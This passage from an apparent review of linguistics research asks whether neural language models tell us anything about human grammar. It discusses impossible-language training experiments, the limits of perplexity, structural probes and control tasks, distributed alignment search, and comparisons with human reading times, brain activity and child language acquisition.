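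Xu and colleagues studied implausible languages instead of impossible ones. They made five changes to the word order of English and five to that of Japanese, one at a time, and trained networks of two designs on 100 million words of each version. By the end of training, the real language had significantly lower perplexity in only one of the ten comparisons. When they used minimal pairs to test the altered word order itself, networks trained on the real language did better in all ten.

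Xu and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the altered text may have caused some or all of these differences. A program found the phrases to swap, and for one of the English changes only 59 percent of its swaps matched a human annotator's. For example, it produced "he active was in the rsp student wing" where the annotator wanted "he active in the rsp student wing was".

### What perplexity measures

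Perplexity may also be the wrong measure of how easy a language is to learn. A network's average surprisal has two parts:

average surprisal = unpredictability of the text + shortfall of the network.

Text has some unpredictability that even a perfect predictor could not remove. Random shuffling increases it, so the high perplexity of randomly shuffled English provides little evidence about the learner. Reversed text is no less predictable as a whole than the original, because anyone can undo the reversal. If a network does worse on reversed text, the difference is therefore due to the network. The same is true of the local shuffles and the shuffles by length.

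Altering a text can also make it more predictable. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues rearranged the noun phrases of four languages into five fixed orders, two of which no known language uses. One of these turns "the three fantastically interesting books" into "books three the fantastically interesting". Networks had lower perplexity on all five than on the real languages, apparently because the rearrangement made every noun phrase follow the same pattern. Imposing the usual English order on English also lowered perplexity slightly, since it removed exceptions such as "a beautiful five days".

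On minimal pairs, however, networks trained on either of the two unattested orders preferred their own order less reliably than networks trained on the real language preferred theirs, in all four languages. A researcher who looked only at perplexity would have concluded that the networks had no preference for human word orders.

Comparing perplexity between languages is even less informative. In the experiment with 12 languages, unaltered Russian, Turkish and Arabic all had higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three. In the experiment with nine, Ziv and colleagues found that perplexity varied more from one real language to another than between a language and its altered versions, which they take as evidence that networks lack human biases. But Russian children learn Russian without unusual trouble, so a language with high perplexity is not necessarily hard for people to learn.

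Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, cite such inconsistencies as a reason to doubt that networks can reliably tell possible languages from impossible ones, but the inconsistencies could equally cast doubt on the measure.

### What people can learn

The direct evidence for Premise 1, that people cannot acquire certain languages, is thin, because nobody could ethically raise a child on an impossible language. The best-known study, by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues in 2003, taught German-speaking adults small parts of Italian and Japanese, along with some invented rules. One rule placed the word for "not" after the third word, and another formed questions by reversing the sentence. Brain scans showed that activity in Broca's area, a region involved in language, rose as people learned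 the real rules and fell as they learned the invented ones.

Bolhuis and colleagues cite this study and a similar one using an invented language as evidence that the human brain distinguishes possible from impossible languages. Futrell and Mahowald point out in their reply to commentators, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), that Musso's volunteers learned the impossible Italian about as accurately and quickly as real Italian.

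Both descriptions are accurate. The scans suggest that people learned the invented rules differently, perhaps by treating them as puzzles, but do not show that people could not learn them. Mitchell and Bowers mention that the volunteers responded faster to the real rules. Kallini and colleagues found roughly the same pattern in networks, which learned both kinds of rule but handled the real ones more easily.

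Stronger evidence comes from a 1993 study of Christopher, a man with a gift for languages but limited abilities in other areas. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) reports that researchers taught him Berber and an invented language called Epun. Christopher and a group of ordinary adults learned the natural parts of Epun. The other adults, but not Christopher, eventually learned to form negatives by reversing subject and verb. None of the participants mastered a rule that marked emphasis on the third word. This fits the idea that humans can't learn counting rules as part of a language, but the study tested only a few adults learning a second language, and a child might learn a rule that they could not.

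### Whether a network must share human limits

Bowers and Mitchell accept that networks find some impossible languages hard, but say that this proves nothing, because under the "no free lunch" theorem a learner that does well on one kind of data must do badly on another. They focus instead on the impossible languages that networks learn almost as easily as English, and argue that even one is enough to refute the claim that networks are adequate models of how people learn language.

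Futrell and Mahowald object that Kallini and colleagues found every altered version harder than English, whereas Bowers and Mitchell had written that only two were. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis, since several versions were only slightly harder. Futrell and Mahowald also reject the requirement that a network share all human limits to be informative, arguing that its biases may still match real properties of language. Their main example is information locality, which may be useful for many tasks besides language.

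Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, propose using networks' successes and failures to improve them. Researchers would collect clear cases of possible and impossible languages, train networks on matched pairs, and work out which biases explain the results. They would then change the networks' design to separate the two kinds better, and repeat the process. For example, current networks have nearly perfect memory for long stretches of text. Weakening that memory might strengthen their preference for keeping related words together, which would support the idea that limited memory has the same effect in people. Kallini and Potts add that learning a language may be a matter of degree, for people as well as networks, so it may be a mistake to look for a sharp line between learnable and unlearnable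 languages.

Bowers and Mitchell are right that a network is a poor model of a child in one respect if it easily learns a counting rule that children cannot. But the network may still be evidence about why languages are as they are. If a network without any bias specific to language prefers a common word order to a rare one, people could have the same preference for equally general reasons, as Xu and colleagues argue. If the network has no such preference, the general biases that let it learn a language are not enough to explain why one order is common, and a special human bias becomes more likely.

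Either result would leave other explanations open. Ziv and colleagues, who treat the network as a stand-in for a theory with little built-in grammar, warn that ease of learning only partly determines which languages exist. A language might also die out because it is awkward to communicate in. And if each generation learns from the one before, a difference in ease of learning too small to matter to any single learner could grow until one kind of language disappears. They suggest testing this by simulating many generations of learners, which none of these experiments did.

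## Finding grammar inside a network, with probes and interventions

A network that puts the right verb after "The keys to the cabinet" may be using phrase structure or a cruder method. To find out which, researchers look at its internal states, the numbers it computes as it turns a text into a prediction.

A transformer processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every word as a list of numbers, often a thousand or more. At the start, the list depends on little more than the word itself. Each layer then mixes in information from other words, so the list for "keys" in "the keys to the cabinet" becomes different from the list for "keys" in "the piano keys". The numbers have no labels, so researchers need a way to work out what grammatical information they contain.

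### Training a probe

A probe is a small model trained to read a property off a network's internal states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built several probes to look for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model made from LSTMs. They used about 40,000 sentences in which linguists had marked every word with one of 45 parts of speech. They ran the sentences through ELMo, leaving it unchanged, and recorded the list of numbers it produced for each word. Then they trained each probe to predict a word's part of speech from its list alone, and tested it on new sentences.

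The simplest kind of probe is linear. For each part of speech, it calculates a weighted sum of the network's numbers for a word, h₁ to hₙ:

score = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ + c.

Training sets the weights a₁ to aₙ and the constant c separately for each part of speech, and the probe chooses the part of speech with the highest score. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was right 97.2 percent of the time.

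### Parse trees as distances

A part of speech belongs to a single word, but most disputes about grammar concern how words combine. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced the structural probe, which looks for the structure of whole sentences. It uses dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", for example, "keys" depends on "are", "to" depends on "keys", and "cabinet" depends on "to". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. "Keys" is therefore one link from "are", even though three words separate them. "Cabinet" is next to "are" in the sentence but three links away in the tree.

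The probe tries to find the same distances among the network's internal states. If hᵢ and hⱼ are the lists of numbers for two words, it calculates

d(i, j) = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖²,

where B is a table of weights that turns each list into a new one, often shorter, and the double bars stand for ordinary straight-line distance. Training adjusts B so that d(i, j) comes as close as possible to the number of links between the words. The same B has to work for every pair of words in every sentence. As White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, a standard procedure can then turn the predicted distances into a tree.

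The distance is squared so that it can match the number of links between two words in the tree. Suppose each link is a step of length 1, at right angles to all the other steps. By Pythagoras's theorem, two words three links apart are then √3 apart in a straight line, and the square of √3 is 3.

The structural probe found about 80 percent of the grammatical links between words when it used BERT's internal states, and about 60 percent when it used states from an untrained network layer. Linking each word to the next one would find about half. BERT therefore gained something from its training, but much less than the 80 percent figure alone suggests.

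Distances also leave out the direction and type of each link in the tree. The distance between "keys" and "are" is the same in both directions, so it does not show which word depends on the other, or that "keys" is the subject. Diego-Simón and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, extended the probe to recover both.

### When the probe does the work

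A flexible probe can score well even if the network has learned no grammar. It might work out from the numbers which word it is dealing with and simply memorize that "cabinet" is a noun. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cabinet" might always count as a verb and "the" as an adverb. No network could have picked up these assignments from text, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing them word by word. They then calculated

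selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with a hidden layer is itself a small neural network, and the size of that layer made a large difference:

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

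The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored within a tenth of a point of the linear one on real parts of speech, but it learned the random ones almost as well. Its high score is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. The problem was worse for dependency trees. A probe with 1,000 hidden units found 92.3 percent of the real links and learned an arbitrary set of links with 93.0 percent accuracy.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between two parts of a network. The linear probe scored slightly higher with ELMo's first layer than with its second, 97.2 percent against 96.6. But the gap was larger on the random task, 71.2 percent against 65.2, so the second layer was more selective. The first layer may just make individual words easier to identify.

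This comparison also points to a weakness of control tasks, because the score on the random task depends on the network's states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection. Its probe, which gives the network the task as a prompt, learned random parts of speech with 74 percent accuracy. That would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests in the same paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Despite the objection, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

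### What untrained networks retain

A probe may also succeed because the network has passed its input along more or less intact. In 2018, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman compared trained networks with untrained ones that had random weights. Probes trained on many labeled examples did surprisingly well on the random networks. The trained networks showed a clear advantage only when the probes had few examples.

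An untrained network scrambles its input, but different sentences still lead to different states. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues drew a general conclusion from this in 2020. No processing can add information about a sentence's grammar that was not in the sentence to begin with, so

information about grammar in the state ≤ information about grammar in the sentence.

A network's state contains exactly as much information about a sentence's parse tree as the sentence itself if no two sentences ever lead to the same state, because the sentence could then be recovered from the state. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this condition is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random starting values, if one ignores rounding. By this measure, an untrained transformer's states contain as much information about the parse tree as a trained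 one's.

It is therefore more useful to ask how easily grammatical information can be extracted from a network's states than whether the states contain it. Many researchers prefer linear probes because the later parts of a network can readily use whatever a weighted sum can pick out. But a network might store some of its grammar in a form that no linear probe can read, and nobody has found a principled limit on how complex a probe should be. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed penalizing complicated probes, using the same idea of minimum description length that Katzir used for training networks. Sutter and colleagues write that research on probes never resolved the issue.

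### Word meaning, and information the network does not use

A probe might find the right links between words without relying on grammar. In "The dog in the garden chewed a bone", it could link "dog" to "chewed" because dogs chew things and gardens do not. Rowan Hall Maudslay and Ryan Cotterell tested for this in 2021 with sentences that followed English grammar but had invented words in place of ordinary ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". Probes trained on normal text did worse on these sentences with every network they tried. One of the two kinds of probe lost about 15 percentage points on average, though in most cases the scores stayed above the baselines. The invented words were also unfamiliar to the networks, so the loss of meaning may not explain the whole drop.

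A network may not use the grammar that a probe can read from its states. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained networks on tasks for which a property such as tense was irrelevant, and probes could still read the property from the networks' states with accuracy well above chance.

In the same year, Yanai Elazar and colleagues tried removing information to see whether a network missed it. The weights of a linear probe define a direction among the network's numbers. If a is that direction, scaled to length 1, then

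h′ = h − (h · a) a

is the state h with everything along that direction taken out. Here h · a is the weighted sum of the numbers in h, with the numbers in a as the weights. Elazar and colleagues repeated this step until linear probes could no longer find the property, then measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words. The accuracy of a probe turned out to be a poor guide to how much BERT depended on the property.

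### Swapping states between two sentences

Removing a direction is one kind of causal intervention, in which researchers change a network's internal state and observe how its output changes. They can test a more specific hypothesis by swapping states between two sentences.

Suppose a researcher thinks a network stores whether the subject is singular or plural and later uses this to choose the verb form. She runs the network on a source sentence, "The keys to the cabinet", and records its state for "keys" at some layer. Then she runs it on a base sentence, "The key to the cabinet", but replaces the state for "key" at that layer with the one she recorded. If her hypothesis is correct and she has chosen the right layer, the network should now predict "are", even though the text still has "key".

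Replacing the whole state is a crude test, because the state for "keys" contains much more than the fact that the word is plural. A method called distributed alignment search looks for a single direction that carries only the property in question. The researcher keeps the network fixed and trains the direction a on many pairs of sentences, until swapping along it has the effects she predicted. If b is the base state and s the source state, the new state is

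b + (s · a − b · a) a.

Suppose each state has two numbers, with base state b = (2, 1), source state s = (3, 4) and direction a = (0.6, 0.8). Then b · a is 2 and s · a is 5, so the swap moves the base state 3 units in the direction of a, to (3.8, 3.4). The new state matches the source along a and is unchanged at right angles to a. The researcher then checks whether the same direction works for pairs she did not use in training.

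### One mechanism for several constructions

Linguists group questions together with several other constructions because all of them contain a filler and a gap. Here are four of these constructions, each with a matching sentence that has no gap:

| Construction | Filler and gap | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him. |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy. |
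| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was … | That the man liked it … |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy. |

A network could pass behavioral tests on all of these constructions by using a different mechanism for each one. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) looked for a shared mechanism in Pythia, a family of openly published language models. They studied the four constructions above, along with embedded questions after "wonder", direct questions and relative clauses.

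They trained directions on some constructions and tested them on others. For example, they could use a direction learned from embedded questions to transfer the effect of "who" into "It was clear that the man liked". The network normally predicts an object such as "the boy" next. If clefts and embedded questions share a mechanism, the transfer should make the network more likely to end the sentence after "liked".

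A direction might pass this test just by making a period more likely, so one control used sentences in which the choice between a period and "him" depended only on whether the verb was "ran" or "liked". The other control was subject-verb agreement over a similar distance, as in "The boy that the man liked is", which should not need the filler-gap mechanism. In single-clause sentences, directions affected constructions they had not been trained on significantly more than they affected either control, wherever in the sentence the researchers intervened. The main results come from a model with 1.4 billion adjustable numbers, and two larger models gave similar results.

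In an earlier behavioral study, from 2024, Katherine Howitt and colleagues trained LSTMs on particular filler-gap constructions and found little sign that the networks generalized to others. This result is compatible with the later one, because the Pythia models are a different kind of network and had learned all the constructions from ordinary text.

The mechanism that Boguraev and colleagues found is also less general than a linguist would expect. Transfer was stronger when both sentences were about people or both were about things, a distinction that makes no difference in the usual grammatical analysis. Directions trained on one clause transferred poorly to sentences with two, such as "I know who the woman said that the man liked". They worked on the opening words, which look the same in both kinds of sentence, but weakened sharply at the first verb and recovered only gradually towards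 the second.

Frequent constructions tended to transfer their mechanism to others, and rare ones tended to benefit. The exceptions were relative clauses, which were the most frequent construction but transferred little, and topicalization, which was rare but benefited little. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to how much these constructions differ from the rest. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and seven constructions are too few to test it.

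### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search assumes that a network stores each property along a straight line. Researchers disagree about how often this is true, so an obvious alternative is to allow more complicated mappings. A researcher would pass the state h through a reversible function φ, replace part of φ(h) with the corresponding part from another sentence, and run φ backwards to get the new state.

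Sutter and colleagues proved that the test is worthless if φ can be any reversible function. For any algorithm that solves a task and practically any network that solves it, some φ gives every swap the effect that the algorithm predicts. Their proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always lead to different states, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output. φ can then act as an enormous lookup table. It identifies the input from the state and encodes whatever value the algorithm would have calculated. After the swap, it returns a state that produces the required output.

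They showed that researchers can also find such functions in practice. The task was to continue texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The hypothetical algorithm stores whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. With a flexible φ, the swaps fitted this algorithm 100 percent of the time even in untrained networks, which had random numbers and could not do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained network, and they improved roughly as the network learned the task.

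Probes had raised the same difficulty, since a powerful enough tool can itself perform the computation that researchers hope to find in the network. Sutter and colleagues also found a limit to this power, as their flexible mapping fit poorly on names that were not in its training data.

Atticus Geiger, one of the developers of distributed alignment search, replied with two colleagues in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). They accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who concluded that a physical system could count as running almost any program if there were few restrictions on how to match its states to the program's steps. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm in this minimal sense, because the mapping gives a researcher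 control over the network's output. But they deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does.

Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should predict what happens in new cases. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and has to say whether "Are the shapes the same?" and "Are the faces the same?" have the same answer. If she judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgments, she should be able to do the same task with arrows instead of faces, as long as she can tell up from down. A contrived mapping that fits only the shapes and faces in the experiment gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter and colleagues struggled to learn the mappings they had proved to exist, but this was true of only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on a version of this task.

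Restricting researchers to linear mappings does not fully remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that no English speaker follows, in which the subject's gender determines the verb's number. "The man next to the counter" would take "is", and "The woman next to the counter" would take "are". When they used linear mappings slightly more flexible than a single direction, swaps in a Pythia model appeared to strongly support the rule.

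A network can have one direction that separates men from women and an unrelated direction that makes plural verbs more likely. A mapping can link the two, so that a difference in gender pushes the network's state towards a plural verb, even though the network never makes this link by itself. In the cases examined, the two directions were at right angles, whereas the corresponding directions for real subject-verb agreement were not.

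A false match is harder to recognize when the hypothesis is reasonable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also studied how Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers, and looked for a variable that records whether to carry a one. In 27 + 64, the units add up to 11, so there is a one to carry. Replacing that information with its counterpart from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. They found a mapping that made such swaps work well. But when they removed the part of the state that the mapping used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. The model apparently did not need that part for addition, though networks can sometimes compensate for a missing component.

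These results leave some doubt about the filler-gap experiment. It used single directions, which are less likely to produce a false match, and those directions also worked on constructions left out of their training, which partly meets the demand for generalization. But if the network had one general direction for fillers and another for gaps, a mapping that falsely tied them together could also transfer between constructions. The constructions would then share something inside the network, but not necessarily the mechanism that links a filler to its gap. Removing the direction and checking whether the network still handles fillers and gaps would help tell these possibilities apart.

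### A neuron for c-command

Futrell and Mahowald ask what linguists could conclude if a search of this kind succeeded perfectly. Their example is c-command, a relation between parts of a sentence that appears in many grammatical rules. Roughly, one part c-commands another if the next larger phrase around the first also contains the second. In "Tom's sister likes herself", the next larger phrase around "Tom's sister" is the whole sentence, so "Tom's sister" c-commands "herself". The next larger phrase around "Tom" is only "Tom's sister", so "Tom" does not c-command "herself". Many linguists think this is why the sentence cannot end in "himself".

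Futrell and Mahowald imagine a neuron, one number in a network's internal state, that responds to pairs of words. In every sentence tested, it is positive when the first word c-commands the second and negative otherwise. They stress that no real experiment would give such a clean result. If one did, they would conclude that c-command is useful for processing English, since the network came to represent it without instruction, and that a learner can acquire it with relatively little built-in bias specific to language. Linguists could use the same method to compare rival theories about which relations matter. The neuron would also suggest how a system of simple connected units, such as the brain, could represent an abstract relation.

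The first of these conclusions needs more evidence than the neuron's perfect record, because Ravichander and colleagues' networks also contained information they had no use for. To show that the network uses c-command, a researcher would have to change the neuron's value and see whether the network then chose wrongly between "himself" and "herself". The neuron could also be tracking a slightly different relation, perhaps one from a rival theory, that picks out the same pairs of words in most sentences. The researcher would therefore also need to test sentences in which c-command and similar relations pick out different pairs.

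The conclusion about learning is an existence proof, so it would apply to children only if the network had trained on input like theirs. However, researchers could use the neuron to answer an objection that behavioral tests leave open, which is that a network might give the right answers without representing anything like the structures linguists describe.

Failing to find the neuron would prove much less. Futrell and Mahowald note that the researchers may have used the wrong method, that people may rely on c-command while networks manage without it, or that neither people nor networks may need it. The first possibility is a real concern in the work on addition. Llama 3.1 adds two-digit numbers correctly more than 99 percent of the time, but a search for single directions failed to find a variable for carrying. The model may use some other procedure, or it may store the variable in a form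 that this method cannot detect. A more flexible search would be less likely to miss such a variable, but more likely to find one that the network does not use.

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by controlling what the network learns from. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, argues that experiments combining causal interventions with controlled learning conditions could help constrain theories of how people acquire language. For example, a researcher could train some networks with the sentences thought to reveal c-command and others without them, then look for the same mechanism in both groups. If she found it in both, and disabling it caused the expected mistakes, she would know that networks of this kind can acquire the mechanism without those sentences.

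## From a network to the human mind

Suppose a researcher has used causal interventions to work out how a network makes verbs agree with their subjects. She needs a further argument to claim that people do the same, because a brain and a transformer are built very differently. Any inference from a network to how people represent or process grammar needs such an argument, unlike an existence proof, which only shows that something is possible.

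### Hard problems with few solutions

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins offered such an argument in 2021, and Futrell and Mahowald adopt it. The argument, which Cao and Yamins call the Contravariance Principle, is that the harder a problem is, the fewer ways there are to solve it. Sorting a list of numbers is easy in this sense. Programmers have proposed scores of methods, so two programs that sort correctly may work quite differently. A problem is hard if a solution has to meet many competing demands. Few designs will meet them all, so two systems that succeed probably have similar designs.

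The best support comes from vision, where Yamins and colleagues found that an image-classifying network matches the visual system of primates. Bruno Olshausen and David Field had already suggested in 1996 why both might detect edges. They looked for a way to represent images accurately with only a few units active at a time, since firing uses energy in a brain, and found a set of edge detectors like those in the visual cortex. Futrell and Mahowald add that even the visual systems of octopuses and their relatives share core features with those of primates, though the two evolved separately.

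Some researchers dispute how well such networks model human vision. But the case for edge detectors doesn't rest only on a resemblance between networks and brains, because Olshausen and Field had derived such detectors from a requirement that any brain has to meet.

Futrell and Mahowald argue that language is a hard problem too. A speaker has to store a large vocabulary, combine words in ways she has never heard, and do it fast. They also point to specific parallels. According to one theory of human sentence processing, which psychologists proposed before transformers existed, a reader who reaches a verb searches her memory for a noun with the right features. Transformers handle agreement in a similar way, by drawing on earlier words according to their relevance. In 2021, Yair Lakretz and colleagues used what they had learned about the inside of a network to make new predictions about human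 performance, and the predictions proved correct. This is better evidence than a resemblance noticed afterwards, because the predictions could have failed.

### Affirming the consequent

Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin object that much of the research comparing networks with people commits a logical mistake known as affirming the consequent. In this case, it goes as follows:

1. If a network works as the human mind does, it will behave as people do.
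2. The network behaves as people do.
3. So the network works as the human mind does.

The conclusion doesn't follow, just as wet grass doesn't prove that it has rained. Elliot Murphy and colleagues repeat this objection in their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald.

The objection is correct if the argument is meant as a deduction. But a match can still make a shared mechanism more likely, just as wet grass makes rain more likely. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by

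P(match | same mechanism) / P(match | different mechanisms).

Suppose a network is certain to match people if it shares their mechanism and has a one in ten chance of matching them if it doesn't. A researcher who began with even odds should then, after seeing a match, put the odds of a shared mechanism at ten to one. If a match were equally likely either way, her odds should stay even. The convergence argument is in effect a claim that a system with a different mechanism would rarely match people on a hard problem.

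That claim is weaker for language than for vision. Photographs are not products of the visual cortex, so a network that develops edge detectors from photographs hasn't copied them from us. But text is a product of the human mind, and training pushes a language model to reproduce any pattern in it, including those that exist because people have limited memories or want to be understood. The model may show the same patterns as people without sharing their causes.

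In their commentary, Jennifer Culbertson, Simon Kirby and Kenny Smith similarly suggest that language models may produce human-like language because people with real communicative goals wrote the training text. In their laboratory experiments, volunteers learn a miniature language and pass it on to the next group, over many simulated generations. If the volunteers only have to learn and reproduce the language, it becomes simple and useless for communication. Structure like that of real languages appears only when they also have to communicate with it. Models trained on text written by other models show a comparable decline. Later models produce probable sentences too often, along with meaningless sequences that no person would write.

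### Marr's levels, sharks and aliens

Two other commentaries, one by Resnik and one by Nair and Phillips, use a distinction that the vision scientist David Marr drew in 1982. Marr described systems that process information at three levels, which for subject-verb agreement might look like this:

| Level | What it describes | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What the system works out, and why | Which verb form goes with the subject |
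| Algorithmic | The steps and representations it uses | Carry the subject's number forward, or search back for it at the verb |
| Implementational | The physical parts that carry out the steps | Neurons or computer chips |

If a person and a network both continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", they match at the computational level in this case. They differ at the implementational level. The convergence argument is about the algorithmic level, where a match is much harder to establish.

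Nair and Phillips give the example of sharks and dolphins, which use different senses to catch prey. Dolphins make clicks and listen for the echoes, whereas sharks rely more on smell and the weak electric fields that other animals produce. Finding and catching a fish is a hard problem, yet it has at least two good solutions. A biologist who had studied only dolphins would be wrong to conclude that sharks must use echoes too.

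But sharks and dolphins also illustrate convergence. One is a fish and the other a mammal, yet both have streamlined bodies and fins because water resists every fast swimmer in much the same way. Hunting in water leaves few good body shapes but several ways of sensing prey. So a problem that is hard as a whole may still have parts with many solutions. To infer that people and networks share a mechanism for agreement, a researcher would need a reason to think that agreement in particular has few solutions, as Olshausen and Field had for edge detectors.

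Resnik's example is a race of aliens who learned language by reading. Suppose they arrive speaking perfect English, having studied only our books. They would prove that the books contain enough information to learn English from, at least for minds like theirs. We still couldn't assume that they process sentences as we do, because they would never have had to keep up with a fast speaker, for example, or work out which object in a room a word refers to.

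Language models resemble the aliens in this respect, and the difference between text and speech affects the problem they have to solve. Marianne de Heer Kloots and colleagues point out in their commentary that English spelling distinguishes "sun" from "son", which sound the same. But speech shows whether "Do you like coffee or tea?" is a yes/no question or a choice between two drinks.

The convergence argument applies only as far as two systems face the same demands, and brains and language models also work under different energy limits. Olshausen and Field's explanation depended on the brain's need to save energy. In their commentary, Bolhuis and colleagues put the brain's power consumption at about 20 watts and cite a report that a data center in Memphis needed 70 megawatts to run 100,000 chips at once. One brain and a whole data center are not comparable units, but language models clearly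 did not develop under the brain's energy limits.

### Reading times

Psychologists have a way to compare networks with people while they process a sentence. They record how long people spend on each word of a text and calculate the same words' surprisal with a language model. They then fit an equation such as

reading time = a + b × surprisal + c × word length + d × word frequency.

The equation includes length and frequency because long words and rare words take longer to read even when they are predictable. If b is reliably above zero, people spend more time on words to which the model gave a low probability, even after allowing for the other factors.

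Many studies have found this effect. Futrell and Mahowald take it as a sign that people, like language models, constantly anticipate what comes next. Speakers also tend to pause before unpredictable words and to pronounce them more slowly. Before neural networks, psychologists could only poorly estimate how predictable a word was, so many of these studies would have been impossible.

However, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that larger models, though better at predicting text, can be worse than smaller ones at predicting reading times. A likely reason is that large models are trained on so much text that they predict rare names and phrases better than people do. This finding is hard to reconcile with the convergence argument, which would suggest that the systems that solve the problem best should resemble people most. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that people predict under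 limits similar to those of networks but more severe.

Surprisal also fails to account for some kinds of difficulty. In "The horse raced past the barn fell", a reader takes "raced" as the main verb and has to reinterpret the sentence at "fell". Marten van Schijndel and Tal Linzen found that people slow down at such points much more than surprisal predicts, perhaps because revising an analysis takes extra steps. Even a perfect fit to reading times would mainly show that the model's predictions matched readers' expectations, and the two could still have been formed in different ways.

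Ziv and colleagues point to another apparent difference between people and language models, using the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died". People struggle with it, and each further embedded clause makes such a sentence harder. The usual explanation is that the grammar allows the sentence, but understanding it takes more working memory than people have. Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think that more time or memory would change how a language model handles such sentences. That is fair for a model that predicts each word in a single pass, but many chatbots now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them something like extra time.

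### Brain activity

To compare networks with brains, researchers essentially train a linear probe to predict brain activity instead of parts of speech. They record brain activity while volunteers listen to a story, give the network the same story, and look for a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers that predicts the recorded activity. Then they test the prediction on parts of the story they held back. Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2025 that the order of a language model's layers corresponds to the order in which activity unfolds in the brain.

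Like other probes, those for brain activity can succeed for uninteresting reasons. Brain activity varies with how quickly the words arrive and how far into a passage they come. If the network's internal numbers vary with these too, they will predict some of the activity even if the network and the brain process grammar quite differently. Murphy and colleagues cite Hadidi and others, who concluded in 2025 that many reported matches between networks and brains depend on such confounds. They also cite a brain-scanning experiment by James Fodor, Carsten Murawski and Shinsuke Suzuki, in which transformers predicted activity less well than models designed to encode the grammatical relations between words.

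That last result shows why researchers should compare rival models. A language model may predict brain activity better than chance and still do worse than an explicit theory of grammar. But a better score would not prove the theory true, since Guest and Martin's objection applies to every model that fits the data.

### Different paths to the same language

In their commentary, Annika McDermott-Hinman and Roman Feiman review evidence that children and networks pass through different stages, which suggests that they learn in different ways. Children's first words include a disproportionate number of nouns for concrete objects. Verbs and adjectives follow, and words such as "of" and "the" come last, although children hear them most often. A language model's early output is full of "the", commas and periods. Children also use single words meaningfully before they combine them, whereas networks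 produce complex sentences long before those sentences make sense.

A similar contrast appears within grammar. Bastian Bunzeck and colleagues describe a study of children learning Finnish and Polish verb endings. The children and a computational model acquired most endings in a similar order. But the children produced the "I" form earlier and more accurately than the "you" form, even though they heard the "you" form very often, while the model followed the frequencies. The children probably learned the "I" form sooner because they wanted to talk about themselves, a motive the model doesn't have.

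Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt add that infants learn which phrases a verb takes by about 15 or 16 months, a few months before they can link a question word to a distant gap. Their explanation is that a child has to know that a verb needs an object before she can notice that the object is missing. In their view, language models offer no comparable account of how one step makes the next possible.

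Children can also go beyond their input. Deaf children who have no access to a sign language invent systems of gestures, known as homesign. These systems distinguish nouns from verbs and mark the subjects of sentences, distinctions that are weak or missing in their hearing families' gestures. At a school for deaf children in Nicaragua, pupils created a new sign language, and each new group of pupils made it more complex. The second group began to use locations in space to show that several signs referred to the same thing. McDermott-Hinman and Feiman doubt that language models could do this, because their training rewards them for reproducing the statistics of the input. Small networks that have to communicate with each other invent simple codes, but nothing close to homesign.

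Finally, people become worse at learning grammar around puberty, even though their general ability to pick up statistical patterns improves during childhood. In language models, by contrast, learning one language speeds up the learning of a second. Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues could produce something like a human critical period only by adding, partway through training, a penalty that made the network less able to change. The penalty looks more like biological maturation than an effect of experience. However, networks that combine information from several senses can develop critical periods without such a penalty, so it isn't clear that the human one requires a mechanism specific to language.

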